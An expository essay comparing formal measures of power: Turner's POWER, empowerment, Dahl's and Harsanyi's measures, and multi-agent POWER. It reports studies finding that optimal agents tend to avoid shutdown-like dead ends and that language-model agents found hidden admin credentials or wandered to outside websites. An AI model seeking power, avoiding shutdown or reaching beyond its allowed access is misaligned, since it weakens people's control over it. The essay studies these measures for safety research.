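# Whose power? Formal measures of an AI's power and the power of the people around it

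## Power as one agent's ability to reach many goals

In AI safety research, an agent's power usually means its ability to bring about a range of outcomes. Several research groups have tried to measure this ability because they worry that capable AI systems will gain control over resources and institutions and that people will lose it. The best-known measure is POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it as how well an agent could do, on average, across many goals it might have.

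When an AI system scores higher on a measure of its ability to reach many goals, everyone else may have lost power, gained some, or seen no change. Because of how the measure works, the score alone does not show which.

### States, policies and value

POWER applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. For example, a household robot starts on a landing. It can go down to the cellar, where the door locks permanently behind it, or through a one-way door into a study. From the study, it can move back and forth to an adjoining kitchen or stay in either room indefinitely. The four places are the *states* and the moves are the *actions*. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In this example, every move succeeds.

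A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, such as "from the landing go to the study, from the study go to the kitchen, then stay". A *reward function* represents a goal by giving each state a number. For the goal of being in the kitchen, the reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step from now and 0.81 if it comes two steps from now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The *optimal value* of a state for a given goal, also called attainable utility, is the largest discounted total the agent can expect to collect from there under any policy. For the kitchen goal, it is 10 in the kitchen, 9 in the study, 8.1 on the landing and 0 in the cellar.

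This model has only one decision-maker, but game theory has terms for situations with several. In a *constant-sum game*, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. Chess is an example if a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A zero-sum game is a constant-sum game in which the total is zero. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when each picks the three throws at random with equal chances. If one starts to favour rock, the other gains by playing more paper. Many agents act on behalf of a person or organisation, called their *principal*. For example, a house seller is the principal of an estate agent.

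### The definition of POWER

For a state s and a discount rate γ, the definition is:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals, of [optimal value at s − reward at s]

The average is taken over a *goal distribution*, a probability distribution over reward functions. The agent may follow a different policy for each goal, so the formula averages how well it could do if it had each goal in turn. Subtracting the reward at s excludes what the agent receives for its current state, which it can no longer affect. The discount weights on all future steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front is the inverse of that sum, so it turns a total into an average reward per future step. Without this factor, the totals would tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

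Turner and colleagues work through an example with the same structure as the cellar and the study. They draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent in the cellar will collect the cellar's reward forever, whatever its goal, and that reward averages ½. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, its average optimal value is 5. Subtracting the present reward of ½ and multiplying by 1/9 gives a POWER of ½. An agent in the study can settle in whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward, and the larger of two uniform draws averages ⅔. Its average optimal value is ½ + 9 × ⅔ = 6.5, which gives a POWER of ⅔. Neither POWER value depends on the discount rate.

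A choice between two outcomes gives the full 2/3 only if the agent can stay with the outcome it chooses. The paper also calculates POWER for a state from which the agent can visit a second state but cannot remain there, so it receives the second reward at most every other step. That state's POWER is (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. Each additional option raises POWER by less than the one before. A free and lasting choice among n outcomes gives n/(n + 1), so a third room would add only 1/12.

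### What the theorem shows

The paper's main results concern what is optimal across many goals, and they depend on a symmetry in the environment. The futures open to the agent after one action must contain a copy of those open after another, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. In the house, swapping the cellar and the study turns "stay in the cellar forever" into "stay in the study forever", which is one of the futures behind the one-way door. Swapping the rewards of those two rooms likewise turns any reward function that makes the cellar the better choice into one that makes the door better. Every goal that favours the cellar therefore has a partner that favours the door, but some goals that favour the door, such as those with a high reward in the kitchen, have no partner that favours the cellar. Turner and colleagues prove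 that under this condition, and provided the agent has no other route into the two regions, the action with more futures is optimal for at least as many relabelled versions of any reward function as the action with fewer. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a dead end like the cellar, and they derive a tendency to avoid it for agents that maximise long-run average reward.

"Tend" is the right verb because the best policy does not always head for the state with the highest POWER. Turner illustrated this on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, with someone who can teleport to every place on Earth but one. Spending a step on upgrading the teleporter would give this person more power, but for most destinations it is better to go straight there. In a numerical example from the paper, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another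 leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extended the results from perfectly optimal agents to agents that use a wide range of other decision procedures. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), however, proves that no notion of power useful across goals can rank all the options an agent might face. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that the theorems support predictions of catastrophe.

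### Which goals, and how capable an agent

A POWER score is always relative to a goal distribution, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking of states. If the robot's only possible goal is to be in the cellar, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the cellar's POWER is 1 and the study's is 0. Even with uniform, independent rewards, the result depends on what the modeller counts as a separate state, because every state in the model is treated as equally likely to matter. Filan illustrated this with Pac-Man. If the screen at the end of a game shows the score, there are many possible end states, and long-sighted agents tend to prefer staying alive in order to choose among them. Turner agreed that this tendency need not appear if every game ends on the same screen.

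The standard definition also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Under this assumption, anyone who fills in a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of numbers will win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant based on the best policy the agent knows about. Their example has five final outcomes, two of which require actions that the agent would almost never find by chance. With uniform rewards, the agent's power is ½ if it acts at random, ¾ if it has learned to reach three of the outcomes, and ⅚ if it can reach all five. The environment is the same in all three cases, so under this variant an AI's power can rise because it has learned something, without it taking anything from anyone.

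### One agent, with everyone else as environment

These scores are *agent-relative*. They describe the world as a set of opportunities for one agent, and other people enter only through the transition rule, as doors and weather do. If a tenant in the house holds the only key to the kitchen and keeps it locked, the study is one more dead end for the robot, with a POWER of 1/2. The score rises to 2/3 if the tenant unlocks the door and shares the kitchen with the robot. It rises by the same amount if the robot takes the key and shuts the tenant out, because the robot's own options are the same in both cases.

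One could also calculate a score for the tenant, but not from the robot's score alone. It would need its own list of actions, its own goal distribution and an assumption about how the robot behaves. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, score a human this way, holding the robot's policy fixed while they vary the human's hypothetical goal. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" POWER-seeking disempowers other agents.

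Turner had a practical reason for scoring only the AI. His earlier method for limiting side effects, attainable utility preservation, penalises an AI for changing its own ability to pursue a set of other goals. Filan objected on AXRP that when a robot breaks a vase, the loss that matters is the owner's. Turner replied that a human's possible actions are harder to specify than a robot's, which are known. He added that if the owner can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, the robot's remaining abilities limit the owner's loss. This limit holds only while the owner can direct the robot.

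### Empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, does not depend on goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, using information theory to measure how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle in sight, because owning one keeps options open.

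The definition uses *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Empowerment is the largest mutual information between an agent's actions and the later state it senses, over all the ways it might choose those actions:

empowerment(s) = maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later state | s)

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its future. In a deterministic world, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The robot's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits in the cellar and, over one step, log₂ 2 = 1 bit in the study. If a faulty motor sent the robot to a random room regardless of the command, its empowerment in the study would drop to 0, although it would still visit both rooms. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures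 what the agent could do, whether or not it does it.

Empowerment and POWER agree on the house, but only POWER can account for what the options are worth. If the cellar had a panel of ten light switches, the robot locked inside could produce 1,024 patterns of light, or 10 bits. Its empowerment would be far higher than in the study, and POWER with uniform rewards on every pattern would also rank the cellar higher. But a modeller who thinks that no plausible goal concerns the lights can build this into POWER's goal distribution, whereas empowerment has no term for that judgement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result with a different goal-based measure. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose an interface that gives the person broad influence over things irrelevant to their goals, even when another interface would let them attain every goal they might hold.

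The measures also differ in how they treat time. The classic version looks a fixed number of steps ahead and considers only where the agent ends up. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which the result flips depending on whether that number is odd or even. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead measure influence over the whole path.

Recent work often drops the maximum and uses the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy the agent actually follows. This *effective empowerment* can be much lower than the capacity. A robot that always walks from the study to the kitchen scores zero in the study because its action never varies and so carries no information, even though its capacity there is one bit.

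### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

An advantage of effective empowerment is that researchers can estimate it from records of behaviour. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does so for language-model agents that act through text. The method converts each observation and action into a list of numbers and trains a network to distinguish a run's actual future from futures taken from other runs. One score uses only the present observation, and a second also uses the action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action adds to a prediction of the future.

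The researchers could compute true empowerment in two text games, a grid of movable boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting cut empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The team also tested four models of the GPT-4o and o3 generation on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Empowerment and task reward correlated at 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four kinds of site and showed no relationship in the fourth. The correlation was only 0.39 when all sites and models were pooled.

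The failures fit the contrast with POWER, because the models had influence over things that didn't help with the task. Qwen2.5-32B left the simulated Reddit in about 40% of its runs and went to outside websites, including the real Reddit, which inflated its empowerment while it failed its tasks. In a retail customer-service test where every model did badly, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented a variety of invalid commands and got a variety of error messages back.

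In the experiment most relevant to the worry about AI gaining power, Song and colleagues removed the automatic sign-in to a shop's administration panel, so the agent had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (True mutual information cannot be negative; the minus sign comes from the approximation.) They propose using jumps in the score to detect when an agent gains access, without listing those moments in advance.

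The measure looks useful as an alarm of that kind, but the jump reflects only a change in the agent's own power. The estimator uses only what the agent observed and did, so if the shop's owner lost access to the panel, the figure would stay the same unless the loss altered something the agent saw. Song and colleagues list indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions among the things empowerment misses. Running the same calculation on a group would not simply solve the problem. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) starts from the observation that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

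## Power to act and power over others

Political philosophers distinguish *power-to* from *power-over*. Power-to is an agent's ability to bring about a range of outcomes. Power-over is the ability to affect what another agent does or can achieve, including against that agent's will. A castaway who can build a boat and catch fish has a good deal of power-to but no power over anyone. POWER and empowerment measure power-to but not power-over.

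### Two ideas of power

Thomas Hobbes gave an early definition of power-to in the seventeenth century, describing a person's power as their present means of obtaining some future good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) lists several later philosophers who share the idea. Hanna Pitkin pointed out in 1972 that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able". Peter Morriss and Steven Lukes both treat power as a capacity, and Lukes adds that its owner may never use it. POWER also measures power-to, and is close to a numerical version of Hobbes's definition, averaged over many possible goods instead of one.

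The best-known definition of power-over comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957). On his definition, A's power over B is A's ability to make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A policeman does have power over drivers when he sends them left or right at a junction where most would otherwise go straight on.

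Dahl turns this comparison into a number, M, for the amount of A's power over B:

M = probability that B responds if A acts − probability that B responds if A does not act

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1%, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99% and M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request makes the boy go swimming instead.

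M covers one kind of response by one person or group, and Dahl saw no valid way to combine such figures into an overall ranking. For example, he could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought nobody could say who had more power unless they were willing to treat the two relationships as comparable.

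Dahl's definition doesn't specify whether B is worse off. Amy Allen, in *Rethinking Power* (1998), argued that feminist accounts of power had been one-sided, treating it either as domination or as empowerment. In a later book, excerpted in Wordtrade's *Social Power*, she defines power-over as the ability to constrain another's choices in a nontrivial way, whether or not anyone intends it. Eating the last brownie in the house is usually too trivial to count, but might count if the other person is severely malnourished.

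Allen's main example is a basketball coach. The coach decides what happens at practice, who plays in which position and who starts the game, so she has power over her players. But she uses it to build their skills and confidence, and Allen would hesitate to say that she dominates them. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, applies the example to AI. He stresses that the team consents to the coach's authority and concludes that it would be wrong to say she disempowers them. He uses "domination" only for illegitimate power-over, and counts it as a form of disempowerment.

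### Is power-over a kind of power-to?

In 1974 Lukes argued against defining power as power-to, because the definition hides the conflict involved when people exercise power over one another. By 2005 he treated power-over as one kind of power-to, as Allen does. The argument for this view is that another person's action is itself an outcome. When a policeman makes a driver turn left, his power over the driver is his ability to bring about that turn. *The Shapley-Emerson framework and the power-definition paradox* (Wiese, 2012) discusses a 1972 definition with a similar structure by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which Smith has power over Jones if Smith has power with respect to issues that affect Jones's welfare.

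Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, also takes power-to as the basic notion and argues that it can't be reduced to power-over. People often achieve things with the help of others, so not all social power is power over someone. He thinks those who hold the contrary view confuse power over people with the power to succeed despite resistance.

Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that power-to and power-over are different concepts and that no single account should try to cover both. The best argument for this view is that power-over depends on facts about another person, which a list of outcomes can easily omit. For example, a railway signaller switching the points for a driverless train and a policeman directing traffic can both make a vehicle turn left. If the outcome is just "the vehicle turns left", they have the same ability, even though only the policeman has power over anyone.

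A defender of the reduction can answer that the outcome needs a fuller description, such as "the driver turns left although she meant to go straight on". The policeman can bring that about, but the signaller cannot. This answer seems right, and it makes power-over a kind of power-to, but it works only because the fuller description includes the driver's plans. If a measure treats outcomes as states of the world without including people's plans, the reduction does not make it a measure of power-over.

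### The machine and the person

POWER with uniform, independent rewards treats outcomes in just this way. Suppose a woman lives in a valley that will permanently become either a reservoir or a forest. In one world, she has no say, and a machine picks the outcome at random unless an AI sets it to one or the other. In another, she chooses the outcome unless the AI overrides her.

In both worlds the AI has two options, and each leads with certainty to one lasting outcome. Its POWER is therefore 2/3 in both, like the robot's in the study.

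The same formula can score the resident if everyone else's behaviour is fixed. When she makes the choice, she gets the outcome she prefers, and her score is also 2/3. When the machine picks at random, her score is 1/2. It is also 1/2 when the AI picks according to a goal independent of hers, because its choice is effectively random from her point of view.

| World | AI's POWER | Resident's score without the AI | Resident's score when the AI chooses |
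|---|---|---|---|
| The AI sets a machine | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The AI overrides the resident | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The resident loses 1/6 in the second world and nothing in the first. Her final score is the same in both, so finding the loss requires comparing that score with what she would have had without the AI. The size of the loss also depends on the AI's goal. If the AI always ranked the two outcomes in the opposite order from her, she would always get the worse one and average 1/3, whereas she would keep her 2/3 if it always ranked them as she does. The AI's POWER would be 2/3 regardless of how its ranking related to hers.

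As with the robot and the tenant's key, the AI has the same options in both worlds, so any function of those options alone has the same value in both. Empowerment, for instance, is 1 bit in each.

The resident can resist the AI, but her resistance would affect its POWER in the same way as a mechanical fault. If she blocked the AI half the time and then chose for herself, its POWER would fall to 7/12, halfway between 2/3 and 1/2. A machine that jammed half the time and then picked at random would lower it by the same amount. A modeller could give the AI goals that concern the resident, so that overriding her earned a lower reward. The two worlds could then receive different scores, but only because the modeller had put information about her into the goal distribution.

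### Harsanyi's costs and strength of power

A measure of power-over therefore has to include facts about the other person. Dahl's M includes one such fact, the change in B's behaviour. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argued that this is not enough and added two quantities. The *costs of A's power* are what A gives up to acquire or use it. The *strength of A's power* over B is what B would lose by refusing to comply.

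Suppose passing the course is worth 10 to Jones and a holiday without the book is worth 2. If he refuses to read it, he loses 10 to save 2, so the strength of Dahl's power over him is 10. A teacher who could only take away marks worth 3 would probably also get him to read the book, and M might be just as high. But the strength would be only 3, so Jones would refuse if the holiday were slightly more tempting. The teacher's costs also matter, because a teacher who can fail a student with a signature is in a better position than one who must first win a hearing.

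On this view, A gains power over B by making some of B's options better or worse for B. *Power and Social Exchange* (Baldwin, 1978) gives the example of a customer who wants a shopkeeper to sell him a loaf of bread. The customer could pull out a gun, beg, offer a million dollars or pay the marked price. If any of these works, the customer has got the shopkeeper to do something he would not otherwise have done. Baldwin therefore treats ordinary exchange as a kind of power relation, and thinks it unhelpful to describe power as making people act against their will.

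A difficulty with this broad view is that the shopkeeper has also got the customer to hand over money. Harsanyi developed a different, game-theoretic measure of strength for situations in which both parties can put pressure on each other. Wiese argues that any useful definition of power-over needs a reference point, such as a normal or fair price. People say that the buyer has power over the seller if the price is too low, and that the seller has power over the buyer if it is too high, which implies a standard for judging the price.

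Wiese also tests a reference point that requires no moral judgement, which is how much each party would lose if the other left. In his example, one trader has a left glove, four others each have a right glove, and only a pair is worth anything. He divides the gains using the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory based on how much each player adds to the groups they might join. If a pair is worth 1, the owner of the left glove gets 4/5 and each of the others gets 1/20. If one owner of a right glove leaves, the left glove's owner gets 3/4, a loss of 1/20. If the left glove's owner leaves, each of the others also loses 1/20. The losses are equal even though one trader has a monopoly, and they are equal for any two players in any game that uses the Shapley value to divide the gains. Wiese concludes that this reference point cannot show who has power over whom.

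### How much harm one deviation could do

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, take the agents' current policies as their reference point. They study teams of AI agents that learn by trial and error to earn reward, and they want to avoid teams in which one member's failure ruins everything. They define the power of agent j over agent i in a given state as a difference:

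power of j over i = i's expected return if everyone follows their policy − i's expected return if j takes the action that is worst for i on this one step, after which everyone follows their policy again

"Return" is the discounted total reward from now on. The measure is relative, so if every action open to j would reduce i's return by the same 10 points, j has no power over i. It also differs from guaranteed value, the most a person can secure whatever the other party does, because i's policy stays fixed and j acts against i for only one step.

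Li and Dennis illustrate the measure with a game in which two players each choose X, Y or Z. A player who chooses X gets 3, or nothing if the other player chooses Z. A player who chooses Y gets 2 whatever the other player does. If both players normally choose X, each has a power of 3 over the other, and a player who switches to Y reduces the other's power over them to 0. Li and Dennis have each agent maximise its return minus λ times the power others have over it, where λ sets how heavily that power counts. X is then worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so Y is better when λ is above 1/3.

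The penalty has to apply in every state, including those the team would normally never reach. If it applied only at the start, a team whose members had been working separately to limit the damage from a failure would stop taking precautions after the first failure and switch to a fragile assembly line, just when it had evidence that a member was unreliable.

Li and Dennis also prove that a stable set of policies exists under this objective. The standard theorem on Nash equilibria does not apply directly, because each agent's payoff depends on the policies themselves as well as on what happens. They therefore use a modified game in which, with probability λ, an adversary takes control of one of an agent's partners for a single step, and they show that policies have the same value in this game as under the penalty.

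The proof suggested the first training method, in which an adversary occasionally takes over the partner's actions. The second method calculates the power at each step and subtracts the penalty from the reward. It requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so the program can work out what a hostile action would have done.

The researchers tested both methods in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a nearby pot, and each also has a private pot further away. They can make nine soups in the time available if one uses the shared pot and the other a private pot, or eight if both use private pots. The plan for nine is riskier because the other cook can ruin a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient, which nobody can take out. In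 a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion with a 100,000-point penalty. The researchers set λ at 0.25 in the first version and 0.0001 in the second. The figures below are averages over five training runs.

| Version and training method | Team reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
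| Soup, occasional adversary | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| Soup, penalty | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |
| Chemicals, reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Chemicals, occasional adversary | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Chemicals, penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the soup kitchen, the penalty cut the power over each cook by about 60% and reduced the reward by a tenth. With the chemicals, it cut the power by a factor of at least 1,000, with a similar loss of reward. The occasional adversary did not solve the problem there, because it intervened on only about one step in 10,000, which gave the agents little chance to learn from it. The high figures varied greatly between runs, partly because either cook might end up using the shared pot. The agents shared one reward in all of these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about agents whose interests conflict.

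Unlike POWER, this measure differs between the two valleys. Suppose the AI's policy is to leave the decision alone, and we average over the resident's possible goals. One hostile step by the AI would give her the worse outcome forever, worth 1/3. In the valley where she chooses, she would drop from 2/3 to 1/3, so the AI's power over her is 1/3 per future step. In the valley with the machine, she would drop from 1/2 to 1/3, so the AI's power over her is 1/6 per future step.

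But the result depends heavily on the AI's current policy. If the AI already overrides the resident to pursue its own independent goal, she expects 1/2, and a hostile step would again leave her with 1/3. That makes its measured power over her 1/6, half of what it was before it took the choice away from her. If its policy is already to give her the worse outcome, its measured power over her is 0. This method is a reasonable way to look for weak points in a team that works well, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of how much power someone has lost.

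### The coach and the unused threat

The basketball coach has power over her players on all three measures. She gets them to do drills they would otherwise skip, so M is high. A player who refuses may lose her place in the team, so the strength of the coach's power is high too. For Li and Dennis's measure, suppose a season is worth 10 to a player with the coach, 6 without her, and 7 if the coach drops the player from one decisive match out of spite. The coach's power over the player is 10 − 7 = 3, even though the player is 10 − 6 = 4 better off with the coach than without her.

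Better coaching can raise the coach's measured power over the player. If it makes the season worth 12 and being dropped still reduces that to 7, the coach's power rises to 5 and the player's gain rises to 6. None of the three measures compares having the coach with having no coach, so none shows whether the coach has disempowered the team.

M can miss power that works without a spoken threat. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones and Jones reads the book, M is 0.98 even though nobody fails. But if Dahl says nothing and Jones reads the book because he knows what happens to students who don't, the chance that he reads it is 99% whether or not Dahl speaks, so M is 0. Nagel (1968) argued in *Some questions about the concept of power* that Dahl's conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions, which Allen's definition explicitly includes.

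Harsanyi's strength of power handles the silent threat better. Jones would fail the course if he refused, whether or not anyone had told him so, so the strength is 10 in both cases. The costs of the power are less clear. Dahl may lose nothing if the threat works, while failing Jones might mean weeks of appeals, and it is not obvious which figure belongs in the measure. Nagel proposed modifying Harsanyi's concepts to allow for anticipated reactions, but also warned of pitfalls in how Harsanyi had formulated the costs.

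Li and Dennis's measure includes the threat in full, because it depends on what Dahl could do and not on what he does or says. If Jones reads the book and passes, he has 10, and if Dahl fails him anyway he has 0, so Dahl's power over him is 10. If Dahl had never cared about the book, Jones would have his holiday and his pass, together worth 12, and a spiteful fail would leave him with 2, so Dahl's power would still be 10. The measure therefore doesn't reflect the holiday Jones lost because of the threat. It can also miss a threat entirely if carrying it out takes more than one step. If Dahl had to submit a failing mark and confirm it a week later, a single hostile step would do Jones no harm, and Dahl's power over him would be 0. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work.

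## Power in a game between agents with goals of their own

Single-agent POWER treats other people as part of the environment, and Li and Dennis's measure covers only the harm one agent could do to another. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos and Turner (2021) give every player in a game a POWER score. They prove that if the players' interests are completely opposed, the scores add up to at least a fixed total, and to exactly that total when the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

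### Types, strategies and a player's POWER

The setting is a *Bayesian game*, a model of players who may not know one another's goals. Each player first receives a random *type*, which determines how much they value each outcome. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is, but each player sees only their own type. All players then choose an action at the same time. A player's payoff depends on everyone's actions and their own type.

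A *strategy* specifies how a player acts for each type they might have, and it can involve chance, as in "heads half the time". A *strategy profile* lists one strategy for every player. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, a player who knows their own type can work out what each action is worth on average, which is called the action's *interim expected utility*. Brown University's lecture notes *bayesian games* distinguish this interim phase from an earlier one, in which players don't know even their own type, and a later one, in which they know everyone's.

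Suppose Ana and Ben are writing a brochure together. Each is equally likely to want it soon or polished, and each can either rush or polish. If both rush, the brochure comes out soon, and if both polish, it comes out polished. If they do different things, the result is halfway between. Each gets 1 for the outcome they want, ½ for the halfway result and 0 for the opposite outcome. Ben always works towards the outcome he wants. If Ana wants the brochure soon and Ben's goal is independent of hers, her expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ from rushing and ¼ from polishing.

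A player's POWER is the value of the best action for each type, averaged over types, while the other players' strategies stay fixed:

POWER(i, σ) = average over tᵢ of [maximum over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here tᵢ is player i's type, aᵢ is an action open to i, f is interim expected utility, σ is the strategy profile, and σ₋ᵢ is that profile without i's strategy. Ana's POWER is ¾, because the calculation gives the same result when she wants the brochure polished. Her POWER would be 1 if Ben always wanted what she wanted and ½ if he always wanted the opposite, although his strategy is the same in all three cases.

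The formula has no discount rate because there is only one move. In a comment on the post, Turner explained that the other players' actions replace the state used in the original single-agent definition, because they make up a player's situation in a one-move game. He had first thought of defining power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this was not quite right.

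The formula for a player's POWER does not include that player's own strategy. Ana's score would be ¾ even if she always did the opposite of what she wanted.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin showing heads or tails. One player, Even, wins if the coins match, and the other, Odd, wins if they differ. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the payoffs always add up to 1. Each player has only one type, since both always want to win.

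Suppose both players always play heads. Even wins every round and cannot do better, so Even's POWER is 1. Odd loses every round but would win every round by switching to tails, so Odd's POWER is also 1. The two scores add up to 2, although only one player can win each round.

Now suppose both choose at random with equal chances, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither can win more than half the time, whatever action it chooses, so each has a POWER of ½ and the total is 1.

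### The theorem and its proof

By the theorem, the players' POWERs in a constant-sum game with total payoff c add up to at least c, and they add up to exactly c if and only if the strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts with one player of one type. That player's best action is worth at least as much as the average of the actions the player's strategy actually uses, because a maximum is never lower than an average. Averaging over types turns the value of the best action into the player's POWER, and it turns the average of the actions used into the player's expected payoff. POWER is therefore at least as large as expected payoff. The difference is what the player misses by not always choosing the best action:

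POWER = expected payoff + missed gain

The next step adds this up over all the players. In a constant-sum game the payoffs total c whatever happens, so the expected payoffs also total c:

total POWER = c + total missed gain

No missed gain is negative, so total POWER is at least c. It equals c if and only if every missed gain is zero. That happens exactly when no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

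When both players always choose heads, Even misses nothing and Odd misses 1, so the total is 1 + 1 = 2. Stavrianos and Turner explain the excess as double counting. Odd's mistake gives Even a win, which counts towards Even's POWER. The same win also counts towards Odd's POWER, because Odd could have had it by playing tails. Each score is calculated with the other player's strategy held fixed, and the two cannot be achieved together, since Even no longer wins with heads if Odd switches to tails.

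Researchers who compute equilibria already used the total missed gain. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for learning in games, calls it NashConv. For two-player constant-sum games, *OpenSpiel* also defines *exploitability* as half the amount by which the sum of the players' best-response payoffs exceeds the constant. Total POWER in such a game is therefore the constant plus twice the exploitability. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) searches for equilibria by reducing the total missed gain towards zero.

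### Whether power becomes scarcer as players improve

Stavrianos and Turner draw a broader lesson from the theorem, that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. They call this *power-scarcity* and suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them, because once a player stops making mistakes, the others can no longer profit from them. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, since perfect play would beat either of them, but two perfect players can't both have it.

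However, scarcity does not increase with every improvement. In matching pennies, each player's POWER is the probability of the other player's more frequent choice, so the totals are easy to calculate.

| How they play | Even's payoff | Odd's payoff | Even's POWER | Odd's POWER | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Even always heads, Odd at random | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1½ |
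| Even always heads, Odd always tails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both at random | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Suppose Even always plays heads and Odd has been choosing at random. Odd can double its winnings by switching to tails every time, but this also makes Odd predictable, so Even's POWER rises from ½ to 1 and the total rises from 1½ to 2. In the comments, Stavrianos wrote that improving your actions leaves your own POWER unchanged and lowers your opponents'. This is true if improving means becoming harder to exploit, but it can be false if it means winning more against the opponent you have.

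Learning by practice does not always bring players steadily closer to equilibrium. Ganzfried tested several algorithms on a simplified three-player poker game with a five-card deck. Under counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for learning poker, the most that any player could gain by changing strategy alone shrank quickly over the first several hundred rounds of training, but later grew significantly.

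In a constant-sum game, one player's gain in POWER has to be matched by other players' losses only if play stays at equilibrium, where the total is fixed. Away from equilibrium, both players' POWERs can rise together. In matching pennies, for example, this happens if both players stop choosing at random and always play heads. In a two-player constant-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same at every equilibrium, by the minimax theorem, and POWER at equilibrium equals expected payoff. So at equilibrium, POWER can pass from one player to the other only if the game changes. If a new rule let Even win whenever Even showed heads, Even's POWER at equilibrium would rise from ½ to 1 and Odd's would fall from ½ to 0. An AI that gained control of a resource people had been using would change the game in a similar way.

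Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, was uneasy that total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays. He proposed measuring "useful power" as a player's share of the total, so that general incompetence would not make everyone more powerful. Turner replied that it would be misleading to force a quantity that varies into a constant sum, and that everyday intuitions about power may be wrong here. Shares would also not show how much a player could gain by changing strategy. In matching pennies, each player has half the total whether both always play heads or both choose at random. But if both always play heads, Odd could go from losing every round to winning every round by switching to tails, whereas no switch would help Odd against an opponent who chooses at random.

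### Players who want the same thing

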